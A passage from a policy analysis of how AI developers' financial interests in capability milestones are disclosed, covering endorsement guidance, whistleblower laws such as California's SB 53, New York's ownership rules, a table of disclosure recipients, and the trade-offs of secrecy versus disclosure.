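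The agency's guidance on endorsements comes closer than any of these laws to requiring a company to disclose its financial interest alongside a claim. Someone who promotes another company's product must disclose any connection to that company that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect its trust in the endorsement. If OpenAI praised AMD's chips in an advertisement, it would probably have to mention its right to buy AMD shares. The guidance doesn't require a similar disclosure when OpenAI praises its own models, since everyone knows that the seller has an interest.

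### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees may be the only people who can see both a weak test and why the developer chose it. SB 53 protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The legislature removed protection for contractors, and New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

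Other laws fill part of this gap. California generally protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the authorities or a supervisor. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, so it now covers Anthropic's employees. The Dodd-Frank Act bars retaliation against anyone who reports a securities violation to the SEC, even at a private company, and the person reporting can receive 10% to 30% of any penalties above $1 million.

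Companies can still discourage reports. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, which they said made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures.

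An employee also has to recognise a misstatement before reporting it. An engineer who is told to use a cheaper test setting may not know that a payment depends on the result, and the lawyer who knows about the payment may not know that the setting matters.

### Who has to be told about a milestone right

| Recipient | What they can expect to learn about the models | What they can expect to learn about partners' rights |
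|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in a listed developer | Material risks, and enough to keep other statements from misleading | Material contracts, with some terms blacked out |
| Investors in a private developer | Whatever they negotiate, with protection against fraud | Whatever they negotiate |
| Shareholders in a listed partner | Little | The contract, if it is material to the partner |
| Safety officials in California and New York | Catastrophic risks and serious incidents | Nothing in California; names of large owners in New York |
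| EU officials | Technical documentation and evaluations | Nothing routinely |
| Business customers | Capabilities and limitations, under EU law | Nothing |

New York requires a private developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so OpenAI would have to name Microsoft. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, so Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google. Neither kind of developer has to describe the rights attached to a stake. But the state can decide what the ownership statement must contain, so officials could probably ask about milestone rights without a new law.

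### The case for keeping terms secret

Some secrecy is reasonable. If Anthropic's customers knew that it needed another $2 billion of sales by 31 December to receive Google's money, they could wait until late December and demand a discount. Competitors could work out Anthropic's sales forecasts from the targets, and Amazon could use Google's terms when negotiating its own. Publishing a detailed technical milestone might also reveal what a developer expects its next model to do.

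These reasons justify hiding numbers and perhaps test details, but they don't justify hiding that a capability milestone exists, which company benefits when the developer reaches it, or who decides whether it has been reached. Microsoft and OpenAI both knew their definition of AGI, so keeping it from the public didn't protect either of them from the other. The secrecy may have helped them in talks with third parties such as Amazon, but those companies and their customers had a legitimate interest in knowing when Azure's exclusivity would end.

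Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses and about $20 when they earned more for high guesses. When the researchers told the guessers about that incentive, the advisers suggested about $24, and the guessers didn't lower their estimates enough to compensate. A developer might feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing its financial interest. Telling regulators and outside evaluators about a milestone right would probably do more good than telling customers, because regulators and evaluators can ask for the test results and rerun the tests.
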